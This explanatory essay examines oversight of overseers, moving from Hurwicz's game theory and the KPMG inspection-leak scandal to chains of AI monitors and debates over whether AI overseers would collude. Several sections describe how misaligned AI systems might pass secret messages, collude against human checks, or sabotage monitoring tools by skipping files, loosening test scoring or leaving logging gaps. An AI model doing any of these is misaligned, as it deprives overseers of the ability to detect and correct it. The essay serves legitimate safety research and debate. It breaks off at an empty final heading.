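# What human oversight of overseers relies on, and what chains of AI overseers would lack

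## Overseers of overseers, in human institutions and in chains of AI systems

Meta-oversight is the oversight of people or bodies that oversee others. An audit firm checks a company's accounts, a public inspectorate checks the audit firm, and a securities regulator oversees the inspectorate. Police forces have complaints bodies, and regulators have to defend their decisions in court. An oversight chain is a series of overseers in which each checks the one below. AI developers now build such chains partly out of AI systems. One model grades another model's answers or monitors what it does on a computer, and a further model may check the grader. In recursive AI oversight, AI systems check other AI systems, including other AI overseers.

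Whoever is at the top of a chain of overseers seems to need an overseer too, which is known as the regress problem. The problem is about two thousand years older than AI, and the best short treatment of it is by an economist.

### The regress, and Hurwicz's ways out of it

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. He was writing about husbands who distrust their wives. Such a husband can put his wife under guard, but then he has to trust the guards. Plato, about five hundred years earlier, had seen no difficulty in this. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that the city's guardians must stay sober, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

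Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, opened his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), with these two passages and sided with neither. He observed that officials obviously need oversight and get a good deal of it, so the real question is how far oversight can work. A newspaper story in his footnotes describes a small modern chain of overseers. American courts appoint guardians for people who cannot manage their own affairs. Some guardians dishonestly used up their wards' money, the courts struggled to supervise them, and watchdog groups and legislative task forces then tried to improve the courts.

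Hurwicz worked on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. In his account, a set of rules consists of the strategies open to each player and an outcome function that specifies what physically happens for each combination of choices. Together with the players' preferences over outcomes, the rules define a game. A Nash equilibrium of the game is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Hurwicz rejected some economists' conclusion that such an equilibrium enforces itself because nobody has a reason to leave it. The definition compares only the moves that the rules allow, so a taxpayer who can't gain by filing a different honest return may still gain a lot by filing a false one.

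So he widened the game. Let L be a player's legal strategies and I the illegal ones, with no overlap between them. The player's true strategy set is T = L ∪ I, and the true outcome function covers all of T, because an illegal move has consequences like any other. People play this "true game", whatever game the legislators had in mind. Enforcement succeeds when illegal strategies are less attractive than legal ones. In the strong form, for every illegal strategy s there is a legal strategy t such that

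u(t, others) > u(s, others), whatever the others do,

where u is the player's utility. A weaker form asks only that the player be no worse off for staying within the law (≥ in place of >). Hurwicz thought that even this might ask too much, because a normally law-abiding person may lose by obeying when everyone else cheats, and he preferred a weaker concept still, which he did not spell out. A natural candidate would require only that cheating not pay while the others keep the rules. That version has an awkward implication for overseers. The same rules can then support an honest equilibrium and a corrupt one, and in the corrupt one a lone honest guard gains nothing.

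A guard is also a player with illegal strategies, such as sleeping or taking bribes. A second guard assigned to watch him has the same strategies, so each guard needs another, and the supply of guards is finite. Having each guard watch several others reduces the number needed, but Hurwicz noted that the guards may then run out of capacity to watch.

Hurwicz's first way to end the chain of guardians is to use physical devices, which need no guard. A parking lot can have spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit. Some tribes in what is now Washington state punished offenders by leaving them without a boat on an island too far out to swim back from. Hurwicz thought this solution was perhaps the least important, and he gave more weight to people he called intervenors. An intervenor sides with the rules and has the power, money, charisma or standing to correct the guardians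 below. In game-theory terms, intervenors have preferences that rule out cheating and strategies that include ways to influence other people. Hurwicz thought such people were rare but did exist, and that well-run societies try to pick judges and rulers from among them.

Hurwicz also had an answer for cynics who deny that intervenors exist. If the police and their supervisors are corrupt but the supervisors hold elective office, voters can remove the supervisors, and have good reason to, because voters are the people the police fail to protect. The people at the bottom of the chain then become the guardians at its top, and the regress stops. A circle of guards closes the chain in a similar way: guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3.

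Ambition is the last way out of needing an overseer for every overseer. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials, none of them elected, set up a sting that ended in arrests and prosecutions. The sting helped their careers and protected them from blame, so self-interest is enough to explain why they did it.

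These arguments don't guarantee that oversight will work, and Hurwicz didn't claim that they do. He called his evidence "casual empiricism" and gave Prohibition as an example of a law that nobody managed to enforce. The circle of guards is the weakest of the solutions. He wrote that it works if watching produces truthful behaviour, but that condition assumes most of what was in question. Three guards in a circle can also collude by agreeing to split the treasure. Collusion is cooperation between an overseer and the overseen, or among overseers, against those the oversight serves. In the bribed agency, it occurred at every level up to the officials who ran the sting.

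### Five conditions outside the chain of command

Apart from the circle and the spikes, Hurwicz's exits all rely on something the chain itself does not supply, such as a conscience, a career or an angry electorate. Grouping the exits by what they rely on gives five conditions.

Legal sanction is a penalty imposed by law, such as a fine, the loss of a licence or prison. An overseer with something to lose has a reason to do the job properly, and that reason is stronger when the penalty is larger or getting caught is more likely. The sting depends most on legal sanction, since officials who could not arrest anyone would have had no success to build a career on. The island without a boat is also a sanction, because the sea keeps people confined there.

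Many overseers also share the motives of the people they protect, or at least have loyalties and reputations that discourage them from siding with the people they oversee. Intervenors depend entirely on this. So does the circle of guards, because a guard is little use against a corrupt colleague if both have the same reasons to ignore wrongdoing. Honest guards can also fail together if they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. These correlated errors reduce the benefit of each extra guard.

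Hurwicz's game does not model time, yet most of his exits take time. Voters act every few years, and a sting needs preparation. Tyre spikes work until drivers find a way over them, and then somebody has to design better spikes. Human overseers cope because wrongdoers usually adapt slowly enough for them to catch up. Physical devices depend on this most clearly, but elections and stings do too.

Some failures become public and force reform. This scandal feedback makes the effect last when voters remove dishonest officials. In Hurwicz's account, newly elected officials stay honest because they have just seen the public vote out dishonest ones. This requires what he called "an aroused public", and the public needs something, such as a scandal, to arouse it.

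Voters cannot punish failures they never hear about, so their check on overseers depends on outside detectors. These are people outside the oversight chain who can expose its failures, such as journalists, victims or independent evaluators. They can also help with a sting, since the officials who run it have to learn of the bribes from somebody.

### The leaked inspection lists

One American case has all five conditions, though some are only just present. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the PCAOB. PCAOB inspectors choose a sample of each firm's audits and keep the choice secret until they notify the firm. In 2013, they found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 audits they examined at KPMG, one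 of the four largest audit firms. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes how KPMG responded, and KPMG admitted the facts it sets out.

Brian Sweet, one of KPMG's inspectors at the PCAOB, left to join the firm in spring 2015. He took a hard drive of confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year. His pay rose from about $240,000 to $525,000, according to *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, who ran the KPMG office responsible for audit quality, told him in his first days to remember where his paycheck came from. Within the week, Sweet's immediate superior, Thomas Whittle, had asked for the list and got it. Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder, still an inspector, sent him another confidential document.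 She also asked him, he testified, whether to write up a possible flaw in a KPMG audit. He advised against it, and she agreed. KPMG hired her that summer.

The 2015 list came too late to be of much use, because KPMG had already locked nearly all the relevant workpapers, the files that record how the auditors reached their opinion. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader angry at missing a promotion, telephoned Holder and read her the next list, which named 13 KPMG clients. KPMG had already issued its reports on those audits but was still within the 45 days that professional standards allowed for assembling the final files. Sweet, Holder and colleagues spent the next few weeks reviewing the workpapers of seven banks on the list and proposing revisions. David Britt, another partner, sent a routine-looking request to the engagement partners of all 35 banks in a monitoring programme,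 so that nobody would wonder about the seven.

The advance warning worked. The 2016 inspections produced no criticism of how KPMG audited banks' general allowances for bad loans, a long-standing weakness, and Sweet had reviewed two audits that the PCAOB then picked out as examples of quality worth studying. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB replaced those inspections with inspections of KPMG's audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in this area in six. The comparison is rough, because the banks were different and the inspectors now had reason to be suspicious, but it is the closest thing to a measure of what the advance warning had hidden.

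The scheme could have ended a year earlier. The PCAOB (2022) found that a subordinate told Scott Marcello, then head of KPMG's audit practice, in early 2016 that staff had obtained confidential inspection information, and that he failed to take appropriate action. Marcello neither admitted nor denied this. The scheme ended because the group overreached in February 2017, when Wada supplied what Holder took to be the year's final list, 47 companies, and Sweet warned some of the partners in charge of those audits. One of them was appalled and told her supervisor on 6 February, and KPMG's general counsel knew by 13 February, according to the indictment quoted in Going Concern's *Ex-KPMG Partner’s Fraud Trial*. The firm then reported the matter to the PCAOB and the SEC. Meanwhile, Holder and Sweet began destroying evidence, according to Economia's *First of the KPMG cheats jailed* (2019).

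That partner is the closest the case comes to one of Hurwicz's intervenors. She sided with the rules, though her power lay mainly in being able to tell someone who had more. It is unclear how far we can generalise from her. She would not tolerate the stolen lists, but over roughly the same years many others at the firm tolerated cheating on internal training exams. The SEC found that KPMG auditors at every level had been passing each other the answers, and that nobody had reported it to the ethics hotline before the firm began to investigate.

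She was only partly an outside detector. She was outside what Whittle had called the "circle of trust", but she was an auditor at the firm under inspection and reported through its hierarchy. POGO is a clearer example of an outside detector. It went through the trial testimony and found that PCAOB board members had met privately with KPMG leaders and previewed questions the full board would later ask them. It also estimated from LinkedIn profiles that more than 40 percent of PCAOB staff had worked for one of the four big firms. Those findings concern the PCAOB itself and go beyond the conduct that prosecutors called criminal.

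The conspirators' slowness helped the overseers throughout. They had to wait a year for each new list and read the workpapers themselves. Whittle warned Sweet early that his knowledge would lose value as the PCAOB changed its staff and concerns. When the scheme was exposed, the inspectors could still repeat the 2016 exercise on different banks.

Punishment came quickly at first. In April 2017, KPMG announced that six people had left the firm, including the head of its audit practice (KPMG, 2017). In January 2018, prosecutors charged six accountants: Sweet, Whittle, Britt, Holder, Middendorf and Wada. The first four pleaded guilty, and Holder served eight months. In March 2019, a jury acquitted Middendorf and Wada of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both stayed free on bail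 while they appealed. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty. In 2022, Marcello paid $100,000, then the largest fine the PCAOB had imposed on an individual in a settled case.

The criminal cases then collapsed, and no criminal conviction in the affair survives. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain property, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held, in an unrelated case about leaked health-care rules, that a regulator's confidential plans are not property. Prosecutors accepted in July 2023 that the same reasoning covered the inspection lists. Their filing, on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*, conceded that the lists had value only in the exercise of regulatory power. The government dropped the charges against Middendorf and Wada, and the trial court threw out the guilty pleas one after another. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets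 Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that Holder's was the last, in March 2024, long after she had left prison. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Mix-Up Leads It to Drop Cases Tied to KPMG Cheating, Cochran* (2023) reports that the SEC dismissed 42 administrative cases in June 2023, including those against two central figures in the KPMG scandal, because a server fault had given its enforcement staff access to files meant for the staff who help decide cases.

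Legal sanctions therefore had mixed effects. The threat of them did not deter six experienced accountants, and the criminal part later failed on a point of statutory wording. But the firm's penalty stood, careers ended, and the SEC gave weight to KPMG's self-reporting when it accepted the firm's settlement. A firm has a reason to report itself if it expects a regulator to find out anyway and punish it more harshly.

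The reforms were real but fairly narrow. KPMG now locks electronic workpapers within two business days of a report. This closes the gap that made the 2016 scheme possible, but in 2019 professional standards still allowed other firms 45 days. The SEC also required an independent consultant to review KPMG's ethics controls, and required the firm's auditors to take at least 12 hours of ethics training a year. The PCAOB reinforced its safeguards against leaks and promised to keep reviewing its security and ethics rules, according to its *Statement on DOJ Charges and SEC Enforcement Actions*.

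### How developers build a chain out of AI systems

Developers put AI systems into oversight chains because AI models produce far more output than people can read, and some of it is hard for people to judge. Four methods come up repeatedly.

Developers usually improve a language model by comparing pairs of its answers and then training it towards the preferred kind. People made these comparisons at first. In training with AI feedback, another model makes them, guided by written principles. Anthropic described a well-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022.

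In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge, who may know much less than either of them. Each system earns its reward by convincing the judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose when a capable opponent is looking for the flaw. Like Hurwicz's sting, debate rewards one party for exposing another.

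Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues also proposed in 2018, starts with a person who splits a question too hard to answer alone into smaller ones, gives those to copies of an AI assistant and combines the replies. Developers then train a new assistant to give the answers this team would give, but directly, and the person repeats the process with the better assistant. Each round should extend what the person can judge, as long as errors do not build up over the rounds.

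AI monitors are used after training to check agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites. A monitor is a model that reads the record of what the agent does, and in some designs the agent's written reasoning, and scores it for signs of trouble. Depending on the score, the system allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. A developer who doubts the monitor can have another model check it, which again raises Juvenal's question of who guards the guards.

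### Amplified and replaced overseers

The same AI system can assist a human overseer in a chain or take the overseer's place, and the five conditions apply differently in each case. An amplified overseer is a human who still makes the decision but relies on AI systems to examine the matter. A replaced overseer is a position in the chain where an AI system gives the verdict and no human normally reviews it.

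OpenAI's use of a model called CriticGPT in 2024 is a clear example of amplification. CriticGPT wrote criticisms of computer code that another model had produced. These criticisms could identify real bugs or describe ones that didn't exist. A human trainer read them, looked at the code and decided what rating to give.

In the part of training that concerned harmful answers, Constitutional AI used a model as the overseer in place of human raters. The model chose the less harmful of two replies, and its choices became training data without a person judging each pair. People wrote the principles beforehand and tested the finished model afterwards.

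The difference matters because an amplified overseer is still a person. An employer can dismiss her, a court can fine her in some settings, and she may be as appalled as the KPMG partner was. An AI that replaces her has no salary or licence to lose, and whether it has anything like a conscience is disputed. The people who build and deploy it can still be held legally responsible, but they do not see each verdict.

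The line can also blur in practice. A reviewer with a thousand recommendations to get through in a morning may approve whatever the AI system proposes, and the human then oversees it mostly in name. Even a careful reviewer depends on the information she receives. In 2016 the PCAOB's inspectors kept full authority to decide, yet they singled out for praise two audits whose papers Sweet had gone over first.

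## The case that AI overseers lack what human oversight depends on

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The "it" is superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. On a page of the book's online supplement, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they argue that having AIs check each other would not make superintelligence safe. Their concern is with misaligned AIs, which have goals their developers did not intend. The argument has four premises:

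1. AIs capable enough to matter gain more by colluding than by reporting each other to humans.
2. A monitor clever enough to see through another AI's deception is clever enough to betray the people it works for.
3. Catching an AI that cheats does not tell anyone how to build one that doesn't.
4. People may not survive the first serious failure, so there may be no second try.

### Why misaligned AIs might side with each other

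Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a few children who nominally govern a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, which suits the children, who use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. The arrangement lasts until the sociopaths can take the chest. In Hurwicz's terms, informing may be the best legal strategy, but the true game includes robbery, which yields more than any reward the children can offer.

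AIs have more reason to collude if their job is to help make superintelligence safe for people. Success would permanently end a misaligned AI's chance of getting what it wants, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to look hardest for ways to collude when the work is nearly done.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that developers may not be able to rely on rewarding misaligned AIs for exposing each other, even if the AIs have different goals. They expect advanced AIs to have ways of establishing trust that people lack. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, redesign themselves so that others can verify their good faith, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. People could not safely join such a deal, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. Robbing people also would not hurt an AI's reputation among other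 AIs, just as taking eggs from hens does not give a farmer a reputation for theft.

AIs may be able to form an alliance in a simpler way, through frequent contact with each other. Rival colonial powers sometimes cooperated against peoples whose land they both wanted, partly because their envoys dealt with each other far more often than with those peoples. If AIs can exchange thousands of messages between human checks, they can make each other a better offer than a human's before the human learns of it.

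This part of the case challenges two of the five conditions, shared motives and legal sanctions. An overseer that would side with the overseen does not share the motives of the people it protects, and legal sanctions work only while people have the power to impose them. The argument applies mainly to AIs much more capable than today's, but Yudkowsky and Soares cite some present evidence. They report that models from separate training runs can already pass each other secret messages, and that models develop language that people take for gibberish. Collusion would require abilities like these, but having them does not show that models tend to use them against overseers. Experiments on leniency between models test that tendency more directly. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has argued the point with Yudkowsky, disputes that collusion is so hard to prevent.

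### Monitors, warnings and second tries

Suppose a developer sets one AI to watch another for deception. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether the monitor is both smart enough to understand every trick the other AI might use and dumb enough not to be a danger itself. Let c be the capability a monitor needs to catch the AI it watches, and b the capability at which it could successfully betray its developers. A monitor with capability of at least c but below b is both useful and safe, so the dilemma arises only when c ≥ b. They don't show that c ≥ b for any current system. But c rises as the watched AI improves, while b stays roughly the same unless human defences improve too, so the safe range should shrink over time.

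The dilemma also concerns motives, and it is worst when the overseer is replaced. An amplified overseer can look at the evidence herself, but a monitor she trusts can still mislead her by not raising an alarm.

Even a working monitor may achieve little. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. It fitted its carbon-fibre submersible with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and cited them when people said the hull would fail. In January 2018 David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, warned that monitoring was not enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds, and OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges showed a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an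 emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers, like OceanGate, have no theory of which readings are dangerous or what to do about them. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they contrast this with NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers knew the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Their example is sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering and agreeing with users, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after prominent cases that ended in psychosis and suicide.

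This objection to scandal feedback is the part of their argument that applies best to systems already in use, but it is somewhat overstated. A developer who catches a model cheating can at least stop using it, and making a fault rarer helps when each instance does limited damage. KPMG had no theory of dishonest accountants either, but it closed the gap they had used by locking its workpapers sooner.

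That comfort disappears if there may be no second try. After the KPMG leak, the PCAOB could inspect ten other banks. If the first serious failure of a chain of AI overseers leaves a superintelligence in control, nobody will be able to repeat the inspection. Yudkowsky and Soares add that any disaster people survive will probably involve a much weaker AI, so people may draw the wrong lesson from it. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen, for instance, AI companies might say that the world urgently needs better AI for pandemic defence. People would then be unable to learn from scandals or rely on wrongdoers adapting slowly, but only if the AIs could win outright at the first attempt.

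### Godzilla and Mega-Godzilla

In *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, alignment researcher John Wentworth compares using one AI to oversee another with asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. His objection does not depend on AIs going wrong in any particular way. Researchers can list known problems, such as one monster growing much stronger than the other, and propose a safeguard for each. Wentworth thinks a sensible mayor of Tokyo would still refuse, even if he couldn't name a flaw in the plan, because something unforeseen will go wrong and the plan has no way to recover when it does.

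He doubts recovery for three reasons. Developers turn to an AI overseer because they can't spot the relevant problems without it, so they can't spot its mistakes either. In a debate between AIs, they depend on the debaters to notice errors. And if they use one partly trustworthy AI to design the next, they can't count on detecting misalignment in the new one, because they would already have used any better test on the old one. In each case, he argues, developers have no way to detect errors independently of the AIs. How far this is true of present systems depends on the task. People often discover that AI-written code doesn't work, even when an AI reviewer approved it, but they might never discover that a subtle argument about AI safety was wrong.

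Wentworth borrowed the monsters from the computer scientist James Mickens, who had joked about using unreliable software to correct errors in unreliable hardware. Several commenters objected that engineers do this all the time and it works. Server memory commonly corrects single-bit errors and detects double-bit ones, and some storage systems keep three copies of all data so they can restore a damaged copy. Someone replied that these methods rest on information theory, which gives engineers a very good understanding of errors in stored data, and that nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

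Correlated errors also limit how much adding overseers helps. If three overseers each miss 10 percent of problems independently, only 0.1 percent of problems get past all three. But if they share a blind spot that covers 5 percent of problems, at least 5 percent will get past them, no matter how many overseers with the same blind spot are added.

Another commenter suggested a gradual chain that starts with an ordinary Tokyo policeman and moves up through slightly stronger ones, each still doing what the previous one wants. The reply was that a hundred levels only make it more certain that something goes wrong. If each of the hundred links holds 99 percent of the time and a single break ruins the chain, the whole chain holds only about 37 percent of the time. The proposed fix was to interlink many chains so that the whole survives a broken link. This helps only if the chains don't tend to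 break together.

Others in the thread defended competition between AIs, noting that small states get better treatment when several superpowers want their allegiance, and that customers do better with rival firms than with a monopoly. But this only works if the weaker party can choose between the stronger ones, and one commenter doubted that people would have that choice with very capable AIs.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

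A more moderate version of the case assumes neither superintelligence nor a conspiracy. It comes from a review of a safety case that Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025 for the internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers don't want). Phuong and colleagues claimed that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, so lacking either would be enough to make it safe. They tested for both.

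The standard for how stealthy an AI would have to be is based on experience with people. Oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled to succeed.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI, examined this reasoning from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Apart from that, the reviewers had little contact with the company. To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked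 each claim for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. They also modelled the wider system around the model and developed three counter-cases, one of them about human oversight. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the bias of developers who assess their own work.

Their central finding on oversight was that DeepMind had assumed it would work and had given no evidence. Phuong and colleagues had not specified who reviews the model's work, who can block it, how quickly overseers can step in or how overseers would shut the model down. Phuong and colleagues had also not shown that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm by employees, that AI will get at least as much oversight as employees do, or that AI is similar enough to employees for the comparison to hold.

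Barrett and colleagues gave examples of ordinary oversight failing even without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. These examples are weaker than they look because both were accidents, while DeepMind's argument was about sabotage, and Knight Capital's loss was well below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

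The differences between AI and employees are more persuasive. AI can act faster than people and produce more than they can review. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they can all make the same mistake. A model may also be so good at one thing, such as hacking, that reviewers can't follow what it does. Phuong and colleagues had already raised several of these problems but left them unresolved. Companies also save money by reviewing less, and people who have come to trust a model check it less carefully. In one DeepMind test, models swayed human decisions without detection 35 to 56 percent of the time. These objections apply to AI systems in use now.

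The reviewers' most serious objection is that oversight can become circular. If AI helps write the monitors, tests and logging software that will later oversee AI, a misaligned model can sabotage those tools. It might write a search pattern that skips certain files, or slightly loosen the scoring of a safety test. Engineers who trust AI-written code might approve the change, and months later the company would judge a more capable model by the weakened standard. Gaps in logging are especially hard to find, because the logs don't record them. The reviewers thought this scenario had low to moderate plausibility but was becoming more likely.

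Something similar can happen with a model that has no bad intentions. Engineers hand the AI unit tests and documentation, then more senior work, and eventually most new software. At each step people understand less of what the AI is doing, until they can't recognise when something has gone wrong. Barrett and colleagues considered this highly plausible without strong controls. It is easier to believe than a scenario that involves bad intentions, because organisations drift in this way even without AI.

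Even Sweet, at KPMG, did not help write the inspectors' tools, so a model that helped write its overseers' tools would be in a stronger position than he was. Circularity would also weaken outside detectors, because independent evaluators often have to rely on the developer's logs.

### What the pessimists still have to show

Barrett and colleagues showed that evidence was missing, not that DeepMind's oversight fails. They did not claim that severe harm will occur, and they saw the gaps as typical of the field. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. Much of the uncertainty about the oversight could be resolved by the evidence they asked for, which would show how well human reviewers and AI monitors perform in realistic conditions against a model that is trying to evade them, and whether the layers of oversight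 fail independently.

In the story of the city, the sociopaths overthrow the children only once they can take the chest, so much depends on how much useful work people can get out of AIs before AIs reach the equivalent point. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who also takes scheming seriously, argues that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour to improve civilisation's ability to handle the alignment problem. To rule out this approach, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that AIs become able to collude successfully before they become useful enough to help, which the story only assumes.

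Wentworth would have to show that people usually can't recover from the errors of AI overseers. In *Utilizing AI for Alignment*, Eli argued to him that alignment researchers already use weaker AI whenever they run a Google search, and that it makes them more productive. But searching for papers is very different from judging whether another AI is lying, and a researcher can usually tell when search results are useless. Wentworth's argument applies fully only where people have no other way to check the answer, so he would need to show that the most important oversight tasks are like that.

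## The case that AI chains can work by other means

People who reject the pessimists' conclusion can accept that an AI overseer has no career to lose and perhaps no conscience. They argue that its makers have powers over it that no institution has over its human inspectors. If those powers are strong enough, an AI overseer doesn't have to resemble a human one.

### What developers can do to an overseer

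A developer can choose what the overseer sees. The PCAOB could not erase Brian Sweet's memory of its inspection plans when he left for KPMG, but an AI monitor can start each case with only the current file, no memory of earlier cases and no sign of which model produced the work. That makes it hard for the monitor to find a partner for collusion or return a favour. But good judgement often requires context. A monitor reviewing a change to a company's software may need the project's history, which may reveal who wrote the change. A model trained on much of the world's public text also has a great deal of information beyond what it is given for the task.

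Developers can also record everything the overseer reads and writes. Jeffrey Wada passed on the 2016 inspection list by reading it over the telephone, but AI systems on a developer's own computers normally communicate through channels the developer can log. These logs are far too long for people to read, so another AI has to read most of them, and a message with a hidden meaning would look innocent in the logs. Developers can also save every number inside the model, but researchers can interpret only some of them.

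Repetition is the power with the least precedent among human institutions. When the PCAOB wanted to know what the leak had hidden, it had to inspect different banks and accept a rough comparison. A developer can save a monitor's state, run it on a file, then restore the saved state and run it again with one detail changed, such as the name of the model under review. If the verdicts differ consistently, the name affected them. Repetition also helps reveal rare misbehaviour. Suppose a monitor clears a known culprit in 2 percent of runs. The probability that it will do so at least once in 200 independent runs is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. But rerunning the same test does not help detect a mistake the monitor makes every time.

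Before a monitor handles real cases, developers can test it on thousands of cases with planted faults, which is more testing than a human inspector would tolerate. The results carry over only if the monitor behaves the same way in real use, and a capable model that can tell a test from real work might not. Developers can make tests and real cases look alike, which is another reason to limit what the monitor sees. It is harder to know whether the planted faults are as well hidden as a skilled adversary's would be.

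If the monitor fails, developers can retrain it, whereas an employer can dismiss a dishonest inspector but can't change his character. Retraining may remove the fault, or it may only teach the monitor to behave well on cases like the tested ones, and outside observers may not be able to tell which has happened. Retraining a monitor on its past cases also weakens its isolation, because it then carries something from those cases into later ones.

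All five powers belong to the developer. A careless developer may not use them, and they end if the developer loses control of the system.

### Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile

Eric Drexler has worked out how to use several of these powers against collusion. He says that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish the idea around 1990. He published it in his technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

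Drexler disputes the claim that highly capable AIs will inevitably collude. He considers systems that answer questions, treats each as an actor that might lie to further its own goals, and assumes that developers control what information goes into it. Whether such systems can collude then depends on their circumstances. He lists six that developers can arrange to help or hinder collusion, and pairs them with design choices that he thinks developers would often want anyway.

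| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Have several systems propose answers |
| Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete | Use many critics, any one of which can expose a bad answer |
| Similar actors with shared histories | Diverse actors, some with opposed objectives | Give proposers and critics different objectives |
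| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Connect only the parts that need to communicate |
| Repeated decisions and visible actions | Single decisions, little visibility | Apply fixed models to each problem afresh |
| Common knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Train each system only on what its task requires |

Bounded tasks and the absence of memory make collusion harder because conspirators usually keep a bargain in the hope of a later reward or for fear of revenge. Neither reason applies to a fixed model that answers one question and retains nothing. Drexler adds that the systems need not have access to a shared clock, and without one they would struggle to time a joint action.

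Using many AI critics helps most when collusion succeeds only if all of them take part. If 20 critics examine a deceptive answer and each has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing it, the deception survives with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Copies that all made the same choice would be no better than a single critic.

A commenter objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because a large circle makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough allies for a coup. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people. Both can be right, because a coup needs only enough participants, while a cover-up needs everyone to keep quiet. Drexler's design therefore works best when the AIs can do harm only by giving a false answer that any critic can expose, and when people listen to a critic that exposes it.

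Adam Jermyn, another commenter, thought that copies of a model were reasonably likely to collude and that nobody knew how to prevent it. Drexler, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, agreed that copies need careful handling. He would treat several copies as a single source of information for some purposes, restrict the information they can exchange, and probe offline copies by rerunning them from saved states. Many roles, such as designer and tester, also call for systems that aren't copies.

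Jermyn also doubted that the conditions were practical, because developers deploy many models over the internet, where communication is hard to restrict, and large language models learn from much the same text. Drexler replied that each objection described some arrangement that might fail, while he had claimed only that some arrangement would work. Jermyn found this standard unhelpful, since people choosing between research plans need to know how likely each is to succeed. Drexler's reply holds if the question is whether collusion is inevitable, but a developer deciding whether to rely on a particular chain needs to know how likely that chain is to work.

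The industry has also moved away from some of Drexler's conditions. He pictured many specialised services, but a few companies now sell large general models that run in huge numbers of copies. His conditions also fit an agent that spends hours on a project much less well than they fit a model that grades single answers, because the agent makes a long series of connected decisions and sees the results of each.

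Drexler's larger design keeps people in the chain. In what he calls an agency architecture, AI models compete to propose plans and criticise them. People then choose a plan with advice from other competing AIs, which makes these people amplified overseers. Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, while other AI systems monitor budgets, milestones and compliance, and report to people. Drexler argues that this organisation could use superintelligent abilities without containing anything that should be called a superintelligent AI.

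### Where Drexler and Yudkowsky part

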